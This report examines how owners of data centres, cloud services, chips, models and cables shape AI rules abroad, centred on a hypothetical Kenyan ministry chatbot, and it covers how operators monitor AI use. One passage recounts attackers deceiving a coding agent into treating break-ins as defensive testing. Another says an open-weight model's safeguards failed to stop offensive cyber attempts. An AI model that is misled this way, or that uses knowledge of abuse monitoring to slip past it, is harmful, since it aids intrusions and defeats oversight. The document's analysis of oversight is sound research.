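# How the ownership of clouds, data centres and undersea cables shapes the rules for AI in other countries

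## Who owns what when AI runs abroad

AI systems such as chatbots run in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of servers and the power and cooling they need. The host country seldom supplies everything in a data centre. One company may own the building, another may run the servers, and others may have designed the chips, trained the model or laid the undersea cable that carries the traffic. These companies often come from different countries, and each sets terms for the others and answers to its home government.

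Many host countries, where data centres stand or cables land, want computing on their own soil so that foreign governments have less say over it. But home states, where the companies have their headquarters or ultimate parents, can try to reach abroad through those companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American firms run 48% of the data-centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment value. A chatbot in Kenya may therefore come under rules from Washington as well as Nairobi, which can affect whether it refuses a question, who reads its logs and who can switch it off.

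### One chatbot in Nairobi

Suppose a Kenyan ministry wants a chatbot that answers citizens' questions about permits and benefits, and wants it to run inside Kenya. It might use iXAfrica's 22-megawatt data-centre campus in Nairobi. In January 2026 iXAfrica announced that it would host Kenya's first public cloud region for the American company Oracle, according to SubOptic's *iXAfrica Data Centres Collaborates with Oracle* (2026). A cloud region is the cluster of equipment from which a cloud company serves one part of the world. Oracle has yet to open the Nairobi region. On 13 November the company and a senior Kenyan official were still discussing progress, according to Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government*.

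iXAfrica is the site owner. It supplies space, electricity and cooling, and Oracle brings in the machines. Oracle has a similar division of labour with the telecoms company Vodafone, according to Oracle's *Vodafone consolidates 40 global data centers into 6 with OCI Dedicated Region*: Vodafone contributes space, power and cooling in its own data centres, and Oracle manages the rest. A site owner can decide who enters, how much power each rack may draw and which companies may rent at all. Normally it cannot read or change anything on the servers. Its one drastic measure is to cut the power, which would stop the ministry's chatbot along with every other service in the hall, so it makes a poor tool for enforcing a rule about one chatbot's answers.

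Oracle is the operator, the company that runs the servers and sells computing on them. Because it opens and closes accounts, it can require know-your-customer checks, which verify who customers are and what they will do with the service, and suspend customers who break its terms. How much of the chatbot's conversations it could see depends on the kind of service the ministry buys.

Oracle is also a tenant, since it rents from iXAfrica, and the ministry rents from Oracle. A tenant has only the power its contract gives it, and only while the contract lasts. Within the limits of its contract, the ministry chooses the software, writes the chatbot's instructions and sets rules for its own users. A tenant that fills a hall with its own servers, as Oracle will, has far more power than one that rents a few machines by the hour.

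A majority shareholder can choose a company's directors and, through them, decide to whom the company leases and whether it sells. Helios' *IXAfrica* dates the firm's purchase of a majority stake in IXAfrica to December 2022. Helios is a British private investment group that bought on behalf of funds it advises, according to Billionaires.Africa's *Nigerian tycoon Temitope Lawani's Helios buys stakes in two data centers* (2022), so some of the money may come from other countries. The stake does not give Helios access to Oracle's machines. A share sale can move control of a company to another country without moving any servers. South Africa's Vodacom agreed in December 2025 to take control of Safaricom, East Africa's largest telecoms provider, partly by buying 15% of it from the Kenyan government, as Bloomberg's *Vodacom Takes Control of Safaricom in $2.4 Billion Deal* (2025) reported. The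 American company Digital Realty bought the data-centre firm iColo and now runs a Nairobi site that opened in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *New NBO2 Data Centre Strengthens Kenya's Bid* (2026).

If the chips come from Nvidia, an American company, Nvidia has little say over how the buyer uses them after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews proposals to change this, including chips that their maker could disable remotely and chips that work only in approved places. Such chips would concentrate control in a few chip-producing states, at present mainly the United States. For now, the home state's main chance to exert control comes before delivery, when it grants or refuses an export licence.

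For the model, the ministry might choose Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its files and run them without Alibaba's involvement. Alibaba can attach licence terms to the files, but it does not see the ministry's conversations and cannot turn the chatbot off. If the ministry used a managed model service instead, it would send each question to a model that the provider runs. The provider could then filter, record or refuse every request, and would decide where the processing happens. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, lets customers of its own interface restrict processing to the United States or leave it global, while cloud companies that resell such models offer finer regional choices. Neither of Anthropic's settings would keep a Kenyan ministry's data in Kenya.

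Finally, the undersea cable might belong to a group led by a French telecoms company. A citizen in Nairobi whose questions go to a server in Nairobi may never use it. The cable matters when engineers abroad maintain the servers, when backups leave the country, or when the model runs elsewhere. Its owners decide who may buy capacity and at what price, but they need a landing licence from Kenya to bring the cable ashore.

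In May 2026 Nigeria's communications ministry, FMCIDE, launched GovGuide Nigeria, a chatbot that answers questions about government services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. A local company, Publica AI, built it on open Llama models from the American company Meta. In its announcement, the ministry named the builder and the model family, but not who operates the servers or which country they are in. One Nigerian critic, quoted by IT Pulse, asked whether citizens' data stay on Nigerian servers or go to foreign ones. For many deployments, outsiders cannot compare the parties' rules because they cannot identify all the parties.

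### Deployment norms

Deployment norms are the safety controls, monitoring and usage policies that actually apply to an AI system in use. Some of the rules about AI in contracts, statutes and company handbooks have no effect on the person using the system.

Safety controls are technical limits on what an AI system does, such as filters on its answers or training that makes it refuse certain requests. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic brought one of its most advanced models back to international users in July 2026 with tighter safety controls, after a US government order had led to its withdrawal. The tighter controls applied to everyone, including users in Nairobi.

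Monitoring means watching how people use the system. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to break into about thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the attackers deceived the model into treating the work as defensive testing, so the safety controls failed and Anthropic had to rely on monitoring to catch them.

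A usage policy is the set of contract terms that restrict what customers may do with a service and who may be a customer. These terms can bring a provider into conflict even with its own government. Anthropic and the US government fell out over two exceptions the company wanted to keep in its terms, one of them on autonomous weapons. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the government's position as a refusal to let a private usage policy override the state's judgment of what is lawful.

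When a provider runs its own model, all three largely come from that company. With an open-weight model, they come from different parties. Any refusals Alibaba trained into Qwen come with the files, but the ministry's developers can weaken them. Monitoring exists only if the ministry or Oracle sets it up. The built-in controls may also be weak. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers reported in July 2026 that the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

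### Territory and nationality

States can add their own rules, and international law gives them more than one basis for doing so. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct on its territory or with substantial effects there. Kenya can therefore regulate a data centre in Nairobi regardless of who owns it, and its Senate was considering an Artificial Intelligence Bill in June 2026. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. The United States can therefore regulate what Oracle does in Nairobi. Richardson and colleagues describe such a company as a "jurisdictional hook" for its home government, and note that the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

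How much leverage a government has over a data centre abroad through one of its companies depends on what the company does there. Richardson and colleagues count a company as an operator if it either runs the data centre or provides cloud services there. That is a reasonable way to measure the reach of American law, but ordering Oracle to close an account is much more effective than ordering a landlord to act on a tenant's software.

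The Nairobi example gives five states some footing:

| State | Its link to the chatbot | What an order could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | The building, the ministry and the citizens | Everyone with staff or equipment in the country |
| United States | Oracle's headquarters; the origin of the chips | Oracle's accounts, data and service; future chip sales |
| United Kingdom | Helios's headquarters | The shareholder's votes and its decision to keep or sell |
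| China | Alibaba's headquarters | Future Qwen releases, but not files already in Nairobi |
| France | The leading cable owner | Capacity on the cable |

To assess how far a country controls its computing, Hawkins and colleagues look separately at three of these links: where the machines are, the provider's nationality, and the chip vendor's nationality. *Beyond Training* adopts their scheme. Chips fit the two principles least well, because American export rules apply to the product itself and continue to apply after it changes hands.

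Legal claims can cover some parts of a data centre and not others. Njaaga (2026) reported in *Tech firms launch country first sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data* that iXAfrica and two other technology firms launched Servernah Cloud in the same Nairobi data centre in mid-2026, offering it as a "sovereign" home for sensitive data. Once Oracle moves in, American authority over operators will reach Oracle's racks but not Servernah's, while Kenyan law will cover both.

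None of these claims overrides another. Kenya could forbid Oracle to send citizens' records abroad while an American court orders Oracle to produce them, and each would be acting on a recognised principle. Richardson and colleagues expect that governments would have to negotiate to resolve such conflicts.

### From a claim to control

A government can claim jurisdiction over a data centre without being able to obtain its data, restrict its use or make anyone comply. According to Richardson and colleagues, the government's power to do these things depends on its means of enforcement, the company's cooperation and any international agreements in force.

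Nigeria's data protection commission fined Meta $32.8 million over alleged unauthorised data transfers and lack of user consent. According to TechCabal's *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government information access* (2026), the fine was later waived after Meta agreed to cover legal costs and support privacy-awareness work. The commission had a clear territorial claim but apparently ended up with much less than it had announced, and a government ministry went on to launch GovGuide with Meta's support.

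The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 is nearly the opposite case. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told the company to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, and international access to the more widely used one returned only on 1 July. The order's legal basis was open to doubt because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, American doctrine had not generally treated foreign remote access to software services as an export. The order still cut off all access abroad, and no host country's law affected this.

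A state's order about an AI system works only if the state can make the company obey and the company can control the running system. In the Anthropic case both conditions held, because the company was within easy reach of American officials and ran the models itself. Nigeria had trouble with the first condition because it was dealing with a very large company headquartered elsewhere. An order from Beijing about the ministry's copy of Qwen would fail on the second, because the chatbot would keep running even if Alibaba obeyed at once.

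Talk of "sovereign" AI tends to blur who owns what. When Malaysia launched an AI infrastructure project in May 2025, a deputy minister argued that it protected the country's sovereignty because Malaysians would manage and use data stored in Malaysia, according to the national news agency, Bernama (2025). The minister also spoke of localising the Chinese model DeepSeek. Local storage and staff strengthen Malaysia's position, but it still depends on others for whatever it cannot make itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, prefers the term "partial sovereignty", and lists Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya among the countries where Chinese packages of models and hardware allow local hosting but leave the country dependent on Chinese technology. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a state's effective control within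 its borders from its recognition by other states, and worry that companies selling "sovereign" clouds will get to define the word. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) offers a more useful test. It contrasts the older territorial idea of sovereignty with "sovereignty by control", which depends on who can administer the system, who has access to it and who approves changes.

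Comparing chatbots in the Nairobi building could show whose rules apply in practice when the rules of all these parties differ. If location decides, a chatbot in Oracle's hall and one in Servernah's should have much the same safety controls, monitoring and usage policies. If the operator's nationality decides, these should differ. If the model or the chips matter most, the two chatbots should be similar in these respects whenever they use the same ones, whichever company runs the servers.

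## How much of the world's AI infrastructure is run by foreign companies

Foreign companies operate between half and 85% of the catalogued data-centre projects outside the United States, measured by investment value. The range is wide because public sources name no operator for more than a third of that value. Two research groups have done most of the counting. Three researchers linked to the University of Oxford counted the places where the large cloud companies rent out AI chips, while Richardson and colleagues collected announced projects and looked up who operates each one. American companies are well ahead in both counts, but the counts differ widely on the Chinese share, and neither measures how much computing power a site holds.

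### Counting cloud regions

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) maps AI compute, the processing power that AI systems need, by its location, the cloud company's nationality and the chip maker's nationality. These can be different countries. In October 2023 there were AI chips in Switzerland, but American companies owned all the large cloud providers' data centres there, and Nvidia, also American, designed the chips.

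The three researchers studied nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and the much smaller Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. Cloud companies have to show customers which machines they can rent and where, so the researchers could use the companies' websites and ordering menus to list every cloud region and the AI chips available in each.

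ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI chips. These 132 were in 33 countries, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. In 24 of the 33 countries the chips could train AI models, while the other nine had only chips suited to running trained models. Brazil was the only one of the 33 countries in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

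American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Of the 132 regions, 84 were outside the United States and China. European companies ran at most six of those, so American and Chinese companies ran at least 78, or 93%. Only 26 regions were in the United States, so American companies ran at least 61 of the 106 regions elsewhere, or 58%.

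These shares cover only what nine companies offer. Hawkins and colleagues did not count smaller local clouds, such as Servernah in Nairobi, and acknowledge that these may add a good deal to their home markets. With that reservation, they conclude that only the United States, China and a few European countries have AI data centres on their territory that are run by their own cloud companies.

The census grew out of a smaller one. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the regions of the six American and Chinese companies in October 2023 and found 187 in 39 countries, of which 101 offered AI chips. They called countries with chips fit for training the "Compute North", countries with chips better suited to running models the "Compute South", and the rest "Compute Deserts". The earlier census listed AI regions in Argentina, Chile and Peru, which the later one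 did not, and it put China at 27, compared with 22 in the later one. Companies may have withdrawn old chips, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted, so the two counts are not a reliable measure of a trend.

By this measure, most countries still have no AI infrastructure, and people there use AI that runs abroad. For them, the data centre, its operator and the governing law are usually all foreign. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports.

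### Why countries lean towards one power

In *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025) also examined why some countries host American clouds and others Chinese ones. They used the October 2023 data but counted availability zones, each corresponding to one to three large data centres. Outside the United States and mainland China they found 316 zones in 37 countries and territories, of which American companies owned 219 and Chinese companies 97.

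Malaysia and Thailand had only Chinese zones, while Taiwan, Switzerland, Finland, Norway and Sweden had only American ones. Small hosts can easily end up with zones from only one of the two. Malaysia, for example, had a single cloud region at the time, so one company's decision determined the national figure.

The researchers tested three explanations. Cloud companies might follow trade, great powers might push their own companies' data centres onto other countries, or host governments might choose the power they trust more. Trade and alliances fit more than one of these explanations, so military conflict is the most informative variable. Countries in dispute with China should host more Chinese cloud infrastructure if Beijing used data centres alongside coercion, and less if host governments are choosing.

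The statistical model estimates the odds that a given zone belongs to an American rather than a Chinese company. A typical shift (one standard deviation) in a country's imports towards the United States raises the chance of an American owner from an even 50% to about 59%. A similar shift towards a history of conflict with the United States lowers it from 50% to about 40%. But Taiwan had only American zones, even though it imports far more from China than from the United States.

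The evidence is only suggestive, since it covers 37 places at one moment and the effects lose statistical significance once the model accounts for characteristics specific to each country. If the findings are right, the foreign company is often there because the host government accepted it over a rival. Few governments can refuse both. France, for example, launched a "sovereign cloud" in 2009 and closed it as a failure in 2020.

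### Counting by investment

Richardson and colleagues searched by country instead of by company. They asked the AI search tool Perplexity a standard question about "sovereign" computing projects in each of 193 countries, searched by hand where it gave no clear answer, and checked every entry themselves. When they stopped in the third quarter of 2024, they had recorded 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of investment. Because the question asked about "sovereign" projects, the search probably favoured projects described as national and may have missed ordinary commercial ones.

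| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, at home and abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues add the American and Chinese shares and say that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value. That is slightly too high, because China is one of the host countries and Chinese companies are not foreign there. Outside China, they attribute only 6% of projects and 1% of value to Chinese operators, which brings the foreign share down to 49%. The foreign share would be 85% if every unknown operator turned out to be foreign.

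American operators appear throughout the Americas and Europe and in parts of the Middle East. In 26 countries, they account for all the project value that the researchers could link to American or Chinese operators. Chinese operators account for all of it in eight countries, mostly in Africa and South Asia, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia have both, and the American share is larger in all of them except Namibia, where the two are equal. In countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, the researchers found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

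The two research groups disagree most about China. In the Oxford data on availability zones, American companies lead Chinese ones outside their home countries by a little over two to one. Richardson and colleagues' project counts give a similar ratio of three to one, but by investment value the ratio is 48 to one. American projects may be that much larger, but Richardson and colleagues warn that Chinese companies and authorities publish less, and that their figures probably understate Chinese operators. The counts of sites are therefore a better guide to where Chinese companies are present, and the value figures do not show that these companies hardly matter.

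American companies had some role, whether as operator, owner, funder or hardware supplier, in 93% of AI projects by value. Their role in chips is much less open to dispute, since every AI project whose graphics chips could be identified used American designs. This is why US chip rules can reach data centres that no American company operates.

### From 48% to 76%

Richardson and colleagues go on to estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over, either because it stands on American soil or because an American company operates it. They take 54% as the share on American soil. Of the other 46%, they assume that American companies operate the same proportion as in their dataset:

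0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

Using the 56% share for AI projects gives 80%. Both results count all the value with an unknown operator as non-American. Leaving out the unknown 36% raises the American share abroad to 48 out of 64, or 75%. Counting all of that 36% as American raises the share to 84%.

| Assumption about the unknown 36% | American share abroad | American share worldwide |
|---|---|---|
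| None of it is American | 48% | 76% |
| It resembles the known part | 75% | 89% |
| All of it is American | 84% | 93% |

The unknown operators could bring the figure no lower than 76%. The middle row may not be the best guess, because announcements are more likely to name a famous American cloud company than a local firm.

Missing Chinese data would have the opposite effect, making the American share look too high. If the researchers overlooked projects inside China equal to a quarter of everything they recorded, and none had an American operator, counting those projects would lower the American share abroad from 48% to 38% and the worldwide share from 76% to 72%. The worldwide share would fall by only four points because more than two-thirds of the 76% is compute in the United States.

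The 54%, from the market research firm Synergy, is itself doubtful because it covers only hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies. The American share is probably higher for AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025. Using 75% instead of 54%, and the AI share of 56% abroad, the worldwide figure comes to 89%, but only 14 points of that come from American operators abroad.

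The share of data centres in a host country that foreign companies operate matters far more to countries such as Kenya or Malaysia than the worldwide total, which mostly reflects data centres in Virginia and Texas. National shares range from none to all.

### What the counts miss

Richardson and colleagues define an operator broadly enough to include some landlords. Their list of companies to treat as operators by default includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power for other companies' servers. They checked each case and removed companies that supplied only money or hardware, but a landlord that runs the building can still count as an operator. By this rule, Digital Realty's new site in Nairobi would probably count as American-operated even if Kenyan tenants owned every server in it. The 48% therefore overstates how much computing the US government could monitor or restrict in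 detail through American companies.

Investment is also only a rough measure of compute, because companies that order chips in bulk get more for each dollar and building costs vary between countries. Some of the investment may never produce a data centre. The researchers found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, for 12% of all projects, and for 30% of those in Malaysia, 21% in Nigeria and 16% in Kenya.

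The Oxford method records only what customers can rent today, so it excludes unbuilt projects. But it doesn't account for size, so a region with a few dozen AI chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands. The companies keep the quantities secret, and none of the ten experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed, three of them from large cloud companies, would or could give a figure. The number of regions can be a very poor guide to computing power. Australia, Italy and South Korea together had eight regions with AI chips in the 2023 count, yet the Carnegie Endowment names all three as allies without a major publicly known AI data centre in operation. It also finds that Europe's major reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

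Age is the most serious problem for the Gulf and Southeast Asia, where companies have announced a great deal since the data collection ended. In October 2023 the six large American and Chinese clouds offered very little AI compute in either region, and almost none in Africa:

| Host country | Cloud regions | Regions with AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 3 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2 | 1 |
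| Qatar | 2 | 0 |
| Bahrain | 1 | 0 |
| Singapore | 6 | 5 |
| Indonesia | 5 | 2 |
| Thailand | 3 | 2 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 1 |
| Philippines | 1 | 0 |
| South Africa | 3 | 1 |

Outside Singapore, none of these countries offered anything newer than the V100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2017.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has since adopted the Oxford method and automated it, so software now regularly queries the cloud companies' systems. According to the OECD's *AI compute*, the new count covers seven providers but does not yet include Huawei, one of the main Chinese clouds abroad, or Oracle, which is building Kenya's first public cloud region. When that region opens, Kenya will still look like a desert in the OECD's data until the organisation adds Oracle. The count also leaves out private clusters, which companies build for themselves or rent to a single customer.

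Nobody appears to have published a newer count of Gulf or Southeast Asian capacity by operator, and national figures can go out of date quickly. Chinese companies ran all of Malaysia's large-cloud data centres in October 2023, but Amazon opened a cloud region there in 2024 and Microsoft opened one in 2025.

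## What a cloud operator can see and stop

What an operator can see and stop depends mostly on which service the customer buys. A customer can send requests to a model that the operator runs, rent virtual servers and install a model on them, rent whole physical machines, or put its own servers in rented space. The operator sees less as the customer runs more of the system itself.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, made the first full argument that governments could use operators as intermediaries. They wanted operators to secure AI systems, keep records of their customers, verify what customers do with large amounts of compute, and act against those who break the rules. They argued that an operator can do much of this without reading confidential data. It already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so it can estimate how much computing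 a job has used and whether the job is training a model or running one. They were mainly concerned with very large models, where scale itself is a warning sign. But a ministry's chatbot runs on a few chips, and whether it breaks a rule depends on what people ask it and what it answers.

### Managed model service

In a managed model service, the operator's software has to process every question and answer. The operator also knows who holds the account, who pays, how many requests arrive and from which network address. If the Kenyan ministry used such a service, the operator would normally see the address of the ministry's server, not citizens' addresses. It would learn a citizen's name only if the citizen typed it or the ministry's software added it to the request.

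The operator can block a single answer, slow or close an account, or withdraw a model from everyone. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic asked Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to revoke all users' access to them, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available on AWS.

Operators detect breaches of their usage policies through abuse monitoring, of which Microsoft has published the most detailed account. When a request arrives, Microsoft's classifiers, which are models trained to sort text or images, check the question and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft stores no prompts for this filtering. Customers can adjust how strict the filters are, but need Microsoft's approval to turn them off, even partly.

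The results also feed a system that examines the customer's behaviour over time. It gives more weight to frequent or severe harmful content, and to signs of intent such as repeated attempts to bypass the model's restrictions. Microsoft may then have another AI model check a sample of the suspicious exchanges. If that model is unavailable or its confidence is too low, an employee may read them. The employee has to use a secured workstation and get a manager's approval for temporary access.

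If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, but severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension. Here the customer is the ministry, so a few citizens who persistently misuse the chatbot could get the service suspended for everyone.

A request that involves no abuse may also be blocked. AWS advises public bodies to check whether the model's maker allows their use, since some makers restrict automated decision-making. A chatbot that explains benefits could breach such a restriction once the ministry lets it decide who receives them.

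Google Cloud also starts with classifiers and may then log suspicious prompts for its employees to assess. Alibaba appears to depend more on automatic blocking. It screens all inputs and outputs and returns an error when it blocks something, according to Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities*. The guide does not describe any staff review of flagged requests. The guide uses the name of Alibaba's international service but is on the website of its mainland Chinese platform, so the two services may differ in detail.

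Qwen Cloud's customer agreement (2026) allows Alibaba to investigate breaches, access or remove customers' content in connection with them, and report suspected violations to authorities. A Kenyan customer would sign this agreement with Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. According to its mainland China help site, Alibaba Cloud also sells an optional moderation service that detects mentions of political figures, politically sensitive content and several religions. Customers can switch most of these categories on or off, but not certain "red-line" ones.

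#### Who keeps the conversations and who reads them

An operator could check each exchange and delete it at once. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company keeps data longer because sophisticated misuse may be spread over many sessions and accounts, so each exchange looks harmless alone. Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day storage with its Claude Fable 5 model, and its cloud partners now store more data for such models than for older ones.

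| Service | What the operator stores for review | Whose staff may read it | Reviewers' country | Who can have this reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, models it sells directly | Flagged prompts and answers | Microsoft | European Economic Area for deployments there; elsewhere not given | Customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, on application |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Google | Not given | Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default |
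| Google Cloud, newest Claude and GPT models | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Google | Not given | Projects that the model provider approves, for some models |
| AWS, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody | None | Nothing to reduce |
| AWS, Claude Fable models | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | AWS | Not given | Customers eligible for Anthropic's new safeguards programme |
| Qwen Cloud, direct model requests | No content by default | No staff review described | Not given | Nothing to reduce |

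Some other features store conversations for the customer's convenience. According to Alibaba Cloud's *FAQ* (2025), Alibaba saved nothing from direct model requests but kept conversations from its assistant feature with no expiry date.

Only Microsoft promises anything about where the reviewers are, and only for Europe. If the ministry's Azure account were in South Africa, Microsoft would store flagged conversations there, but the employee reading them could be anywhere. AWS promises that conversations with Fable models stay within the "AWS boundary", which is the edge of the company's systems, not a national border. If the customer allows AWS to process requests in several regions, AWS stores the copies in whichever region handled the request, according to its *Data retention*. Google keeps its logs in the customer's chosen region, but does not encrypt them with the customer's own keys.

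A cloud operator may store data outside its home country. In one mode of Alibaba's model service, called "Global", Alibaba Cloud stores data in Virginia and schedules the computing worldwide. A Kenyan ministry using this mode could have its data stored in the United States despite choosing a Chinese operator.

The same model can also have different reviewers on different clouds. On AWS, Amazon's staff do any human review for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic receives no content. Google's customers must agree to share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic. For Claude models on Microsoft's cloud, automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety team, even when the customer has chosen hosting on Azure, according to InfoQ (2026). The article also quotes a Reddit post by a practitioner who said that a client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow the use of Claude through Microsoft because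 of such data handling. All four companies are American, so the operator's nationality cannot explain these differences. They come from the operators' contracts with Anthropic, which can change quickly. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS customers had to accept data sharing with Anthropic, a setting that AWS now describes as legacy and unused.

Large customers can usually negotiate more privacy than small ones. Google exempts customers with a signed master agreement from human review when they use its own models, but not those on its standard online terms. Microsoft considers applications to end storage and human reading only from customers it manages directly or through certain programmes. Automated checks may continue after approval, and if they find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on or risk losing access. So whether an employee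 abroad can read Kenyans' questions may depend on how the ministry bought the service.

Eligible customers in Anthropic's new programme keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search for signs of serious misuse. The alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Anthropic developed the programme with more than 100 customers, and most of those it names are large American companies. The design suits a bank worried about stolen passwords. But if the customer itself were the abuser, it would receive the warnings about its own conduct, and Anthropic does not explain in its announcement what would happen next.

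### Rented virtual servers

A virtual server is a share of a physical machine that behaves like a separate computer. The ministry could rent several from Oracle, install Qwen on them and connect its website. Citizens' questions would then go to software the ministry controls. Oracle would know who held the account, the type and number of servers, how long they ran, and the addresses and volume of network traffic. It would normally have no reason to collect the questions.

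A cloud operator can usually access the memory of a customer's virtual server because it controls the hypervisor, the software that divides the physical machine. Customers depend mainly on the operator's promise not to look. Alibaba promises not to access or use customers' content without their consent, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Security Compliance FAQs*. Chips that encrypt memory while they work can add a technical barrier. Customers can also encrypt their model files before placing them on a rented server. Alibaba Cloud publishes a procedure for this, with an optional gateway that protects questions and answers in transit.

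Without access to the conversations, the operator cannot filter individual answers. It can block network connections, limit how many AI chips the account may rent, or suspend the servers. If someone complained that the ministry's chatbot was giving dangerous advice, Oracle could ask the ministry to fix it, and shut down the whole chatbot if the ministry refused.

A customer's arrangement is not always clear from the product name. Microsoft offers models through a single catalogue, but customers can run some of them on dedicated virtual machines that they manage themselves, as described in Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*. Two ministries could both use "a model on Azure" and differ greatly in their exposure to Microsoft's monitoring.

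### Rented whole machines

A customer that rents a whole machine installs its own operating system. The operator typically runs no software beneath that system, and so lacks the easiest way to look inside the machine. The operator normally still runs the management controller, a small separate computer on the main circuit board that reports temperature and power use and can restart the machine. It also sees the traffic that passes through its network switches.

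This gives the operator a good picture of how hard the machine is working but very little information about why. The operator can disconnect the machine, restart it or take it back at the end of the contract. To read the ministry's conversations, it would have to tamper with the hardware or its built-in software, which is a much more serious step than opening a log.

### Space for the customer's own servers

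If the ministry bought its own servers and put them in iXAfrica's building, no cloud operator would be involved. iXAfrica would control entry, electricity and the lease. It would also see how much power each rack draws and, if it also sold the internet connection, the traffic.

A site owner often does not know who uses the equipment. When the ministry rents from Oracle, a know-your-customer check by iXAfrica would identify Oracle but might not identify the ministry. Each company in such a chain can check its own customer, but regulators who want the final user's name need every company to ask for it and pass it on.

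### Inferring the workload without reading it

Operators that cannot read a customer's data can still estimate what it is doing. The simplest estimate multiplies the number of chips by their top speed and the time they ran:

maximum compute = chips × operations per second × seconds

If the chatbot runs on eight Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could perform at most about 2 × 10²² operations in a month. The American executive order that Heim and colleagues used as their case study required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The eight chips would need about 400 years to perform that many. Oracle could therefore tell from the bill alone that the ministry was not training such a model.

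A large bill is harder to interpret, because a popular chatbot can use as many chips as a training run. The pattern of use helps tell them apart. Training tends to keep a whole cluster busy for days or weeks, with the chips constantly exchanging data, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users. A customer can blur these patterns by mixing jobs, or hide its total use by renting from several operators. Even if Oracle could classify every job correctly, it would learn only that the ministry is running a model, not whether that model explains permits or profiles applicants.

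Power consumption can reveal more. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) measured the electricity used by a rack of scientific computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and tried to identify the programs running on it. It detected particular programs in 95% of the cases in which they were running (a recall of 95%). A site owner has this kind of data without access to the servers. But the researchers had already recorded the power patterns of the scientific programs they were looking for, and a site owner has no such recordings for an unfamiliar tenant.

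Later research recovered the content of some encrypted chatbot answers from network traffic. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each packet. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss and colleagues (2024) used packet sizes to work out the length of each word fragment, then trained a language model to guess the text. They accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and inferred the topic of 55%.

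In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise, from packet sizes and timing, only whether a conversation was about a chosen topic, such as money laundering. They tested the classifiers on 28 language models. The classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations found with the share of alarms that were correct. A more realistic test assumed one target conversation for every 10,000 others. For many models, every alarm in that test was correct, but the classifiers found only 5% to 20% of the target conversations.

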